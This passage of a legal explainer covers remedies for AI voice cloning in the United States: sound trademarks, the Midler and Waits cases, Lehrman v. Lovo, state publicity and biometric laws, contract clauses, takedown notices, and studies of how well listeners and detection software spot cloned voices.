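| Says other words in the same advertisement | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Sings a new song labelled as AI | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Greets listeners in a parody sketch | Probably fails | Probably fails |

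**The cookware advertisement with the greeting** copies both the registered words and the voice to sell something. The trademark claim is weak because, according to Bloomberg Government, a sound mark protects only against confusingly similar uses for related goods or services, and frying pans aren't entertainment. Still, celebrities often lend their names to kitchen products, so a court could well find that listeners would assume Swift had a deal with the advertiser. It would be sensible for Swift to also claim false endorsement, since that claim doesn't depend on which services she listed in her registration.

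**The same advertisement with other words.** Suppose the clone says only, "I've cooked with these pans for years, and you'll love them." The advertisement is just as deceptive, but it contains none of the registered words. The Reed Smith lawyers say such a clone will usually fall outside the registration. Bess Morgan, a trademark lawyer at Loeb & Loeb (2026), agrees that the mark protects "a discrete phrasing of words said in a certain way". To rule for Swift on the registration, a judge would have to decide that her voice is the real trademark and that the words hardly matter.

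Gerben has become more cautious about whether registering a spoken phrase protects the voice. In April he wrote that registering the phrases was "about the voice itself", and he called the legal theories behind the filings strong. In November, discussing Julia Louis-Dreyfus's podcast introduction, he said that courts could limit such a registration to the words spoken and that nobody knows what they will do.

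False endorsement is the better claim here, as it was for Waits. Its weak point is that Swift would have to prove a good share of listeners thought they were hearing her, though surveys can help. The advertiser might reply that plenty of women sound a bit like her, which would be a decent argument if the clone were poor and the advertisement never hinted at her name.

**The song labelled as AI.** An amateur songwriter writes a song, has the clone sing it, and posts it for free under their own name with a clear note that the voice is AI-generated and Swift wasn't involved. Music is close to the services Swift listed, so in that respect the registration fits better than it does for cookware. But the song doesn't use her greeting, the label makes confusion less likely, and the songwriter can argue that the Rogers test protects an artistic work that doesn't mislead anyone.

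The songwriter's weak point is the label, because somebody else may repost the song without it, and new listeners could then easily take it for a leaked Swift track. Swift's position would be much stronger if the songwriter had passed the song off as a leak, because even the Rogers test doesn't protect a work that explicitly misleads people about its source. A label also helps less against claims that don't depend on confusion, such as right-of-publicity claims.

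**The parody.** A comedian posts a sketch in which the clone says "Hey, it's Taylor" and then urges fans to buy the fourteenth edition of the same album. The sketch uses the exact registered words, yet it is probably the safest of the four. Its audience is unlikely to think Swift is behind it, and mocking how she sells records is a clear artistic reason to imitate her. Earning money from views wouldn't necessarily change this. The TMCA notes in an article on AI celebrities that platform revenue doesn't by itself turn the use of a celebrity into advertising.

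The comedian could lose this protection by being too subtle. A good human impressionist usually sounds slightly wrong, which helps the audience get the joke, but an AI clone may sound just like Swift. If the sketch circulates as a ten-second clip of Swift apparently insulting her fans, many people will believe it is real. Selling T-shirts under the name "Hey, it's Taylor" would also be risky, since a court would then apply the Jack Daniel's decision and ask whether buyers were likely to be confused.

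### Whether the strategy is worth trying

Supporters of these registrations mostly argue that existing law leaves gaps. The law firm Knobbe Martens suggests that federal trademarks could help celebrities in states that don't recognize a right of publicity. ArentFox Schiff's *Look What You Made Me Do* adds that a trademark claim, unlike a copyright claim, doesn't require proof that anyone copied a recording. Both points are correct, but a false endorsement claim is already available nationwide under federal law and doesn't require proof of copying either. Buckland and Chelliah also say that almost every state now has some claim against the unauthorized use of a person's identity.

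Deterrence is a better argument for registering a phrase. Jonathan Pollack, one of McConaughey's lawyers, told *The Washington Post* that the threat of a federal trademark lawsuit could put people off (*Celebrities are filing trademarks to combat AI clones. Should you?*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He admitted that the approach is a "round peg in a square hole" but called it the best he and his colleagues can do at the moment.

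Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, is more skeptical but accepts part of this. He told the same newspaper that the registrations seem designed to publicize McConaughey's and Swift's willingness to go to court. He said a certificate with a number on it will "sometimes impress people", and that sometimes this is enough. For an actual dispute, he pointed to other laws. McConaughey could use a state right of publicity if a clone of his voice read an audiobook, for example, and fraud laws could help if someone exploited a celebrity's likeness for financial gain.

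Rothman told the newspaper that registering sound clips isn't entirely new. She predicts, without endorsing the argument, that more actors and singers will use such clips to "claim that their voice itself is a mark". She also stressed that Swift and McConaughey could rely on unregistered trademark rights if they proved that their likenesses are part of their goods and services.

The strategy is weakest where no sale is involved. Matthew Hintz told Sterba that trademark law isn't meant to give people general control over how others use their persona. The clones that worry him most include a fake McConaughey delivering a monologue on YouTube and a cloned voice narrating a podcast. People who make clones like these may never use the registered phrase, or may not use it to identify anything they are selling.

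A failed lawsuit could also leave celebrities worse off. Gerben IP's *Josh Gerben Answers NYT Dealbook’s Questions About Taylor Swift’s New Trademark Filings* gives this as a reason why nobody has yet brought a big case over celebrity deepfakes. Gerben says owners want a dispute they are very likely to win, because a bad precedent could make it "open season" on their rights. The cookware advertisement with the exact greeting would be a good first case, but a court could decide it without ruling on other words in the same voice, which is the issue celebrities most want settled.

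Swift also has a reason to be careful about arguing for very broad trademark rights, because she is defending a trademark lawsuit. The Las Vegas performer Maren Wade says that *The Life of a Showgirl* threatens the brand she built around the word "Showgirl". International Business Times UK's *Taylor Swift's Showgirl Trademark Battle Deepens* (2026) reports that Swift has asked the court to dismiss the case and that her lawyers deny consumers are confused. It would be awkward for her to argue in that case that buyers can easily tell two "Showgirl" brands apart, and in another that they would connect an unrelated sentence with her registered greeting.

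The registrations are probably worth having for someone as rich and as often imitated as Swift. They cost little by her standards, make the clearest cases easier, and may persuade some platforms and advertisers to back down. But they add little in the more common case where a clone says something new.

Registered phrases would do even less for most other people, few of whom could register one. Rothman pointed out that a person who did might be unable to enforce the mark if the public didn't recognize it as something that person uses to sell goods or services. A teacher with a few hundred customers could perhaps stop a rival from opening maths lessons with a clone of her registered sentence, but the registration probably wouldn't help her if the rival used her cloned voice to teach fractions without that sentence.

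## Suing in the United States over a copied voice

The teacher whose rival sells fractions lessons in her cloned voice has a better chance under state law, which can protect the voice itself and not just a registered sentence. But state laws vary: some cover only advertising and trade, some protect only well-known voices, and most predate the technology for copying a voice from a short recording. For people who aren't famous, the best guide is a lawsuit by two working voice actors in New York.

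### Which state's law applies

A claimant first has to work out which state's law applies. Courts often look to the state where the claimant lives, but the place of use can matter too. New York's statute, for example, covers only uses within New York, although an advertisement on a national website can qualify if the advertiser has customers in the state.

Moving the lawsuit to a state with a stronger law doesn't necessarily help. When Tom Waits sued over a Doritos commercial, the advertisers said they had believed in good faith that it was legal, because courts in other places had decided differently. Waits lived in California, and Boochever wrote for the court in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992) that another state's law can't define a Californian's rights.

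The claimant also needs a court with power over the defendant. A company that sells subscriptions in the claimant's state can usually be sued there. Someone who posts anonymously from another country may never respond to the suit, even if the law is on the claimant's side.

She then has to check whether the law covers voices and, if so, whether it covers imitations. A statute can list "voice" and still protect only sounds the person actually made. Bette Midler faced this problem in the 1980s.

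### Bette Midler and the backup singer

In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials with popular songs of the seventies to remind young professionals of their college days. The agency wanted the original singers but couldn't get them for ten of the songs, so it used soundalikes. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down after learning that the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as she could. After the commercial aired, many of Hedwig's friends told her they thought the singer was Midler.

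The agency had a license for the song and never used Midler's name or picture, so her case depended entirely on her voice. The trial judge thought the advertisers had behaved like "the average thief" but found no law against it. A federal appeals court disagreed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Noonan (1988) wrote that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face" and that the advertisers had taken part of her identity. Under his test, a professional singer can sue in California if her voice is distinctive and widely known and somebody deliberately imitates it to sell a product. He added that the ruling did not outlaw every imitation of a voice in advertising.

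This right comes from the common law, meaning earlier court decisions. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, mentions voices, but Noonan reasoned that Midler couldn't use it because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's rather than hers.

It isn't clear how this reasoning applies to an AI clone, because no human imitator like Hedwig is involved. A claimant can argue that a clone built from her recordings uses her own voice, since the voice belongs to nobody else. The company can reply that its model generated new sounds that merely resemble her voice, as Hedwig's singing did. The claimant has the better argument if the company fed her recordings into the system to get that particular voice. Her argument is much weaker if the company used another speaker who happens to sound like her.

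The appeals court sent Midler's case back for trial. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that company officials admitted at the trial to telling Hedwig to imitate Midler. Midler won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *J385* course notes. The Jewish Women's Archive's *This Week in History* dates the award to October 1989 but credits it to the appeals court, which had ruled more than a year earlier and awarded no money.

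### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

The Waits case shows what a jury has to decide under Midler's test. The agency Tracy-Locke took inspiration for a SalsaRio Doritos radio commercial from "Step Right Up", a Waits song that mocks salesmen. Waits refused to do commercials and had said so publicly for years. The agency hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had perfected an imitation of Waits over ten years of playing his songs. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he might lose the job because he sounded too much like Waits.

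The agency's executive producer was worried too, and recorded another version with a different singer. On the day of the release, the executive in charge of the account called a lawyer, but told him only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music. The agency recommended Carter's version to Frito-Lay and promised to cover the cost of any lawsuit. More than 250 radio stations broadcast that version in the autumn of 1988.

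At trial, the advertisers admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. The difference matters because anyone may sing in a rough, bluesy style. The judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe that he was performing. It was not enough that they were reminded of him or thought the singer sounded like him. A voice counted as distinctive if its qualities identified it with a particular singer.

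The jury found for Waits, and the appeals court left him with $2.375 million plus his lawyers' fees:

| Reason for the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of his services | $100,000 |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 |
| Damage to his goodwill and future publicity value | $75,000 |
| Punitive damages against Tracy-Locke | $1,500,000 |
| Punitive damages against Frito-Lay | $500,000 |

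He had won another $100,000 for false endorsement, but the appeals court removed it because his other damages already covered the same harm. Most of the money was punitive damages. The agency's staff knew about the three-month-old *Midler* decision and went ahead anyway. An advertiser who cloned a famous singer's voice today would find it even harder to claim ignorance of the law.

### Who counts as widely known

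The advertisers also argued that Waits wasn't famous enough, since only his fans and music insiders knew him. The appeals court rejected this argument. Boochever wrote that a singer doesn't have to be a superstar, and that damages can be lower for a less famous one. It was enough that a large number of people across a relatively large area knew the voice.

Most people still fail this test. A teacher's pupils and their parents may recognize her voice at once, but a few hundred people in one town are not a large number across a large area. Even if a clone deceived everyone who knows her, she would have no claim of this kind. She also isn't a professional singer, although courts might extend the rule to other performers. *Voice Misappropriation in California*, an article by the law firm McPherson LLP, interprets the test as narrow even for celebrities, who have to show that the voice makes up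 enough of their identity.

The test is so demanding partly because the judges had a financial harm in mind. Midler and Waits could have charged a lot for singing in a commercial, and the advertisers took that value without paying. Nobody would have paid the teacher to endorse a product, but she has lost control over what people hear her say.

Statutes are often more generous. Section 3344 protects any living person and sets a minimum award of $750, so a claimant doesn't need a famous name. In 2011 a federal judge let ordinary users sue Facebook under it for putting their names and pictures in advertisements shown to their friends. Facebook settled for $20 million, and users who filed claims received about $15 each. Those users had an easier case than the victim of a voice clone because Facebook had used their real names and photographs.

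### How Lovo got two actors' voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are professional voice actors in New York. He has worked on television shows such as *Blue Bloods*, and she has appeared in advertisements and a Marvel video game, but most people would not know either by name. In 2024 they sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration by subscription. In July 2025 a federal judge decided which of their claims could continue. At that stage he had to assume their account was true, and Lovo could still dispute it later.

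According to *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), both actors sold their recordings through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. An anonymous user contacted Lehrman in May 2020 and said the recordings were for academic research. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the buyer wouldn't use the scripts for anything else, then delivered the recordings for $1,200. Lovo's lawyers later identified the buyer as a Lovo employee.

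Sage had a similar exchange in October 2019 with a user called "tomlsg", who the actors say was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. He told her that he needed test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear them. She asked whether he would broadcast them, and he repeated his assurance. He paid her $400.

The actors found out in July 2023, when they listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating part of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow", apparently the default voice in its software, and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played Sage's real recording next to the clone in a pitch to investors.

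Their lawyers told Lovo to stop in August 2023. Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices had hardly sold, and that it had removed them. The actors say the voices remained available. They sued in May 2024 and asked to represent other voice actors Lovo had copied, as well as customers who had bought the voices.

### The claims that failed

Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the false endorsement claim because clients buy these actors' voices as the service itself. He compared the voices to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar, which an earlier court had treated as the calendar's content and not as a sign of who made it. He also feared that a broader rule would let an established actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. He did accept that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, and he said federal law doesn't limit these claims to celebrities.

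The false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo may have been wrong to promise customers full commercial rights, but the federal statute covers false statements about a product's nature or qualities, not its licensing.

On copyright, Oetken held that the rule allowing people to imitate a recording by making new sounds covers computers as well as human mimics. He also rejected the claim that Lovo had helped its customers infringe, because the actors hadn't shown that any customer copied an actual recording.

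The claim about training failed because the actors never explained what training was. They said many times that Lovo had used their recordings to train its model, but the judge couldn't tell what Lovo had copied or how. He let them try again and suggested that they could use publicly available information about AI to explain the process.

He also dismissed the fraud claim. New York limits fraud damages to victims' out-of-pocket losses, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. The fraud claim also relied on the same false promise as their contract claim. Three other state claims failed because New York's publicity statute replaces them.

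### The claims that survived

The contract claims survived because the actors had asked what the recordings were for before handing them over. Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages were too incomplete to be contracts and didn't identify the company. Oetken found that the messages covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use, which was enough at this stage, and that Lovo's people using screen names made no difference.

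Without those messages, the actors would have had a weaker case. Fiverr's standard terms let buyers use a voice-over forever and for any purpose except commercials, which required an extra payment. Those terms might well have covered training a model.

The most useful ruling for other people concerns sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. A claimant has to show that somebody used her name, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She doesn't have to be famous. Lovo raised several objections:

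- It said the law didn't cover digital copies of living people, because in 2021 the legislature had passed a separate rule about copies of the dead. Oetken replied that New York courts had already applied the older law to computer-made images of the living, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently.
- It pointed out that it had sold the voices under invented names. He said this would be a huge loophole, since anybody could copy a person's voice and escape liability by calling it Kyle Snow.
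- It said the actors had missed the one-year deadline, which normally runs from the first publication. He let the claim continue because the software kept producing new clips, and each might count as a new publication. He left the final answer for later, so this is a risky argument to depend on.

The actors could also continue their claims under New York's consumer protection laws. Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights, but subscribers could be liable for using the voices without the actors' consent. Anyone who buys a synthetic voice for an advertisement therefore has good reason to ask where the seller got it. Sage also kept one copyright claim, over Lovo playing her real recording to investors.

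Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, called the opinion "a useful map", although she might not agree with all of it (Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*; ROP means right of publicity). Other courts don't have to follow the opinion, because it is one trial judge's reading. The actors then tried the training claim again. By October 2025 they were defending it in a brief in *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025) that described how Lovo trained its model and how this affected the market for their recordings.

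### How four states compare

The teacher's prospects depend heavily on where she lives. The table shows the main state laws for living people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024, and Illinois added its rules on AI copies in January 2025.

| State | Who can sue | Uses covered | Are toolmakers liable? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Any individual | Advertising and sales, and knowingly making an unauthorized voice public | Yes, if the tool's main purpose is making unauthorized copies of people | Court order, losses and the defendant's profits |
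| New York | Any living person | Advertising or trade in the state without written consent | No special rule, but a seller of clones can be liable | Court order, damages, and extra damages for knowing use |
| California, section 3344 | Any living person | Products, advertising and sales | No special rule | Court order, $750 or actual losses if higher, profits, punitive damages |
| Illinois | Any individual | Commercial use, and knowingly distributing an unauthorized digital replica | Possibly, if they help after learning of a violation | Court order, $1,000 or losses and profits if higher, punitive damages |

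A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's definition of "voice" expressly includes a simulation, so a claimant there avoids the difficulty Midler had with the California statute. Tennessee is also the most promising of the four for someone whose cloned voice appears in a humiliating video that advertises nothing, because its law doesn't require the publisher to have been selling anything. But the law exempts uses the First Amendment protects, such as news reporting and parody.

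The rule about toolmakers is weaker than it sounds, because a company that offers cloning for audiobooks and translation will say its main purpose is legitimate, even if many customers misuse it. The Presley estate's lawsuit against Suno may let courts decide how the ELVIS Act applies to a general-purpose music generator.

California amended its law in 2025 to speed up removal. Since January 2026, if a judge issues an emergency order without waiting to hear from the defendant, the defendant normally has two business days after receiving it to remove the material. For most people, quick removal is worth more than the $750, although they still have to persuade a judge first.

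### Whom to sue and what to prove

The person who used the clone is often not the best defendant, because a scammer may be impossible to find and a teenager is unlikely to have money for damages. An advertiser and its agency are better targets, and the jury in Waits's case held both liable. The company that supplied the voice is a realistic defendant if it sells that particular voice, as Lovo allegedly did. It is much harder to sue a company that only provides a cloning tool to which a stranger uploaded the recording. Defendants may also argue that federal copyright law overrides the state claim, although this argument failed in both singers' cases.

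The claimant then has to prove that the voice is recognizably hers. Lehrman and Sage had statements from colleagues used to hearing small differences between voices, and Lovo had helped their case by advertising its clones as practically indistinguishable from the originals. The teacher could ask parents and former pupils whose voice they heard, before anyone told them about the dispute. Evidence that her rival had downloaded her lessons would help her even more, because then he couldn't easily say the likeness was a coincidence.

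She must also show that she didn't consent, which can be hard because many people have agreed to broad terms on a freelancing site or a video platform without reading them. In California, the Midler claim also requires proof of deliberate imitation. That proof may be in the defendant's emails or prompts, which a claimant generally gets only after the case survives the first attempt to dismiss it.

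Former radio host David Greene recently got past that stage. He says Google copied his voice for NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google has said the voice belongs to a paid actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's argument that the case should end before any evidence was heard. If Google is right about the actor, Greene will be in a position much like Midler's. He will need evidence that Google set out to imitate him and didn't just choose an actor with a similar voice.

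### What it costs and what it is worth

Filing a lawsuit in federal court costs $405, usually a tiny part of the total bill. The first major ruling in the actors' case against Lovo took 14 months and ran to 60 pages. A dispute like that can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees before trial. Some lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, but only if they expect the winnings to be large.

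Fame affects damages even under laws that don't require it. The jury valued Waits's services at $100,000, while Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 for his recordings. Someone who has never sold a recording may struggle to prove that their voice has any market value. Some states allow damages for distress, but the claimant has to convince a jury of the amount. For the teacher, the best measure may be the rival's profits from the lessons, if there were any.

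California's section 3344 requires the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. This can make a small claim affordable, but a claimant who loses may have to pay the company's lawyers. The claimant may also have to pay them if the company persuades a judge early on that the lawsuit targets protected speech and has a weak case. A lawyer can advise on both risks before the claimant files.

California's small claims court is a cheaper choice for a modest claim against someone local. An individual can ask for up to $12,500, and the filing fee is at most $75. Lawyers generally can't represent either side at the hearing. But small claims court is a poor place to seek an urgent removal order, which many victims want most.

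Deadlines for suing are short. New York and the Illinois publicity law allow one year from publication, while California generally allows two. Lehrman and Sage filed their lawsuit ten months after hearing the podcast, and parts of their claim were already at risk by then. It is sensible to see a lawyer within weeks of discovering a clone, even if a polite letter might settle the matter.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois

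Another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, can apply even if nobody ever hears a clone. It covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get the person's written permission. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data.

A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the court can add legal fees. She doesn't have to be well known or prove that she lost money. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park for taking her teenage son's thumbprint, even though she claimed no other harm to him. The deadline for suing is five years. In 2024, however, the legislature limited each person to one award when a company collects the same data repeatedly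 in the same way.

The main difficulty is what counts as a voiceprint. An ordinary recording isn't one, so the claimant has to show that the company extracted data from it that could identify her. A speaker embedding, the set of numbers that many cloning systems use to represent a voice, looks like a good candidate, since similar numbers can be used to recognize speakers. A company might answer that its numbers help to generate speech and can't be used to identify the speaker. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument from Meta about measurements of faces. It would be even harder to challenge a model that was trained on thousands of voices without storing a separate profile of each.

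The law also applies only to cases with a real connection to Illinois, and only to whoever collected the voiceprint, so it wouldn't help against an advertiser who bought a finished clone from somebody else. But it suits people whose voices a company has processed without asking. In December 2025, for instance, Katelin Cruz sued the makers of the Fireflies note-taking assistant in a federal court in Illinois. She says the assistant recorded and analyzed her voice in an online meeting, although she had never signed up for it.

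Other lawsuits challenge the use of voices to build AI systems. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported in August that nine companies faced claims that they had taken people's recordings without consent. That month, Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss cases brought by audiobook narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). If courts let such claims go ahead, people might be able to sue before a recognizable clone of their voice appears.

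Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians are trying a related argument against Suno in a proposed class action over the use of artists' identities (Houghton, 2026, *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*). They filed it in a federal court in Massachusetts and accuse the company of extracting the attributes that identify a musician (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). They will probably have to deal with the distinction between style and voice that mattered in Waits's case, because a system can learn a singer's style without reproducing the singer's voice.

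### Before signing away a recording

A good contract is cheaper than any of these lawsuits. California has also made some bad ones unenforceable. Since January 2025, a company can't rely on a clause allowing a digital replica if all of the following are true:

- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
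- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated replica terms nor a union contract covering them.

New York and Illinois have similar rules. These rules help against a vague sentence hidden in a long agreement, but they don't guarantee a fair price. A clause that clearly describes how the voice will be used can be enforceable even if the person signed it without advice. The California rule applies only to agreements for personal or professional services, so it may not help someone who accepted an app's terms just to use the app.

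Union members have more protection. SAG-AFTRA, which represents American actors and many voice performers, won detailed rules on replicas in the film and television contract that ended its 2023 strike. Producers need clear consent that describes the intended use. If they make a replica with the actor's participation and use it for new scenes in the same production, they generally pay for the days the actor would have worked. If they build one from old material, they have to negotiate a price. The rules exempt ordinary editing that leaves a performance much as the actor gave it. That contract ran until 30 June 2026, so performers should check the terms of its successor before agreeing to a replica. The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

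Someone without a union or a lawyer can still ask a few questions before sending a recording:

- **Who is the buyer, and what is the recording for?** Lehrman and Sage asked the second question, and the answers are the basis of their contract claims. They didn't know who was asking. It is worth insisting on a company's real name, and saving the messages somewhere other than the website where the sale took place.
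- **Does the agreement allow training or cloning?** It may do so without using either word. Phrases such as "any purpose" and "all technologies now known or later developed" can be broad enough. Permission to edit a recording should not include permission to generate new speech.
- **How long does the permission last?** If it ends, the company should have to stop selling the clone and delete the recordings and any voice profile made from them. It may be impractical to remove one person's influence from a large model, which is a reason to refuse training in the first place.
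- **Can the buyer pass the rights on?** Oetken mentions the granddaughter of the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, whom a court stopped from using his name and likeness in her business because he had assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society. A voice actor could likewise lose control if a small studio sold its rights to a much larger company.
- **What happens when somebody uses the clone?** A single fee for an afternoon's recording is a poor bargain if the buyer can generate narration for years. The performer can ask for a payment for each use, and for a ban on political, sexual or other material that she would never agree to read.

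For a small job, one sentence may be enough: "You may use this recording only for the project described above, and may not use it to train AI or to create a synthetic version of my voice." The buyer should agree to it in writing before receiving the file. If the website's standard terms give the buyer broader rights, the seller should add that this sentence takes priority.

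## Finding, proving and removing a cloned voice online

A contract doesn't help when a stranger clones a voice from a public video. Suppose a pupil tells the maths teacher that an online video uses her voice to recommend a betting app. Suing would take months, but she can complain to the website the same day, for free and without a lawyer. She should save the evidence, check whether the clip reuses a real recording, choose the right form, write the complaint, and take it further if the website doesn't act.

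### Saving the evidence

Someone whose voice has been cloned should save the clip before complaining, because the uploader may delete it after learning of the complaint, and a lawyer or another website may need it later. Downloading the file is best. Recording it with a phone held up to a speaker adds noise and loses detail that an expert could use. If the site doesn't allow downloads, a screen recording with sound is the next best option.

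She also needs the full web address, the uploader's account name, and the date and time she found the post. A screenshot should show the title, the description, any AI label and the comments. Comments from people who think she is speaking are particularly useful because they show that others recognize her. But nobody should copy or forward sexual material involving anyone under 18, even as evidence. It is safer to write down the address and give it to the police.

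The usual problem is finding out about a clone too late. Lehrman and Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, only learned about theirs from a podcast. YouTube's likeness detection tool looks for AI copies of people who sign up, but it was launched for faces, so it may miss a video that contains only a voice. Most people depend on someone they know to hear the clip and tell them.

### When a copyright notice works

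Next, she should compare the clip with everything she has recorded. If it contains part of one of her lessons, she may be able to send a copyright notice, which is often the quickest way to get something removed. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives platforms a safe harbor, which protects them from liability for users' infringing uploads if they follow set steps. One step is to remove material promptly after a valid notice, so platforms have a strong reason to act.

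The notice must identify the copyrighted work and say where the copy is. It also needs contact details, a signature, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that nobody authorized the use. The sender must confirm that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they are entitled to act for the owner. Most large platforms have a form for this. Anthropic's *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property* is a typical example, and senders can submit notices online or by post.

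A notice can work if the video includes her actual recording, if the clone reads a script she wrote, or if the uploader uses her own footage as a background. It doesn't work if the video copies only the sound of her voice. It can also fail if somebody else owns the recording. A radio station probably owns its interview with her, and her school may own lessons she recorded as part of her job.

Sending a copyright notice about a pure clone is a bad idea, even though platforms know how to process one. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform will then normally restore the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the original notice sues. The sender could also have to pay damages for knowingly making a false claim. Some cloning companies add to the confusion by handling voice complaints like copyright complaints. Fish Audio (2026), for example, tells people who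 file a DMCA request that it will check their identity and evidence of ownership, but nobody has a copyright certificate for a voice.

### Whether people can hear the difference

If she never said the words, she has to persuade a moderator that the clip is synthetic and that the voice is hers. Ordinary listeners are much better at recognizing whose voice it is than at telling whether it is synthetic.

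For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each. In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the typical listener said it was the same person 83% of the time, compared with 11% for pairs of different people with similar voices.

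The second test asked 300 other people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They mistook 39% of the clones for real people and 33% of the real people for AI. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. So the teacher's colleagues can be good witnesses that a clip sounds like her, but their opinion that it is AI-generated is weak evidence.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners could barely detect clones. The researchers cloned 40 speakers with the same service, using about four minutes of audio from each, and played one sentence per voice to 50 people in Britain. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, which was not a significant difference. In a follow-up, 50 new listeners also heard 40 AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. These listeners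 were fairly good at spotting the uncopied AI voices, but still judged 70% of the clones to be human.

The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings, so listeners had fewer clues than usual. The test is probably a fair guide to how well people detect a cloned voice in a polished advertisement, but it probably underestimates how well they would do with a long, rambling video.

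In the largest recent study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged clips from 138 speech systems. They spotted fakes about as well as players of a similar game in 2021, but correctly accepted only 64% of real clips, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but the newer recordings may have been harder to judge, since some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021.

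| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes taken for real | Real voices taken for fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 300 | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong, online game | 1,768 | 29% | 36% |

Players of the game missed a smaller share of fakes overall, partly because some came from older, less convincing systems. They missed 39% of the fakes from commercial services, the same share as in Barrington's experiment.

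Other studies from 2026 are less useful for estimating error rates. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that people were right about recordings of scam calls only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, but it tested just 22 people. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better than chance with voices, but that being good at spotting fake faces didn't make them good at spotting fake voices.

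Practice may help a little. Players in the online game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. They saw the answer each time, but the better players may also have stayed longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't improve their judgments. A moderator with a few seconds for each complaint is unlikely to do much better than the people in these experiments.

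### What detection software can prove

Software is usually better than people at recognizing synthetic speech. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, although Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology. By the end of October 2026, 13 systems had scored above 95% on a leaderboard run by the testing company Podonos, according to a post cited in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one of those systems.

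Detectors have done much worse on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on fakes that people had shared or submitted for checking in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. Freely available audio detectors were scored on how reliably they ranked fakes above real clips, and their score fell by 48% compared with earlier tests. A fall of that size leaves even an excellent detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

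One reason is that new voice generators leave different traces. In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent generators and found that a detector could do well on one generator and fail on another. They work for a company that sells detection, and report that its product was nearly perfect. Training on the right material seems to help. In *Fake Speech Wild* (2025), a detector trained partly on social media clips had an average error rate of 3.54% when adjusted to miss fakes at the same rate as it wrongly flagged real speech.

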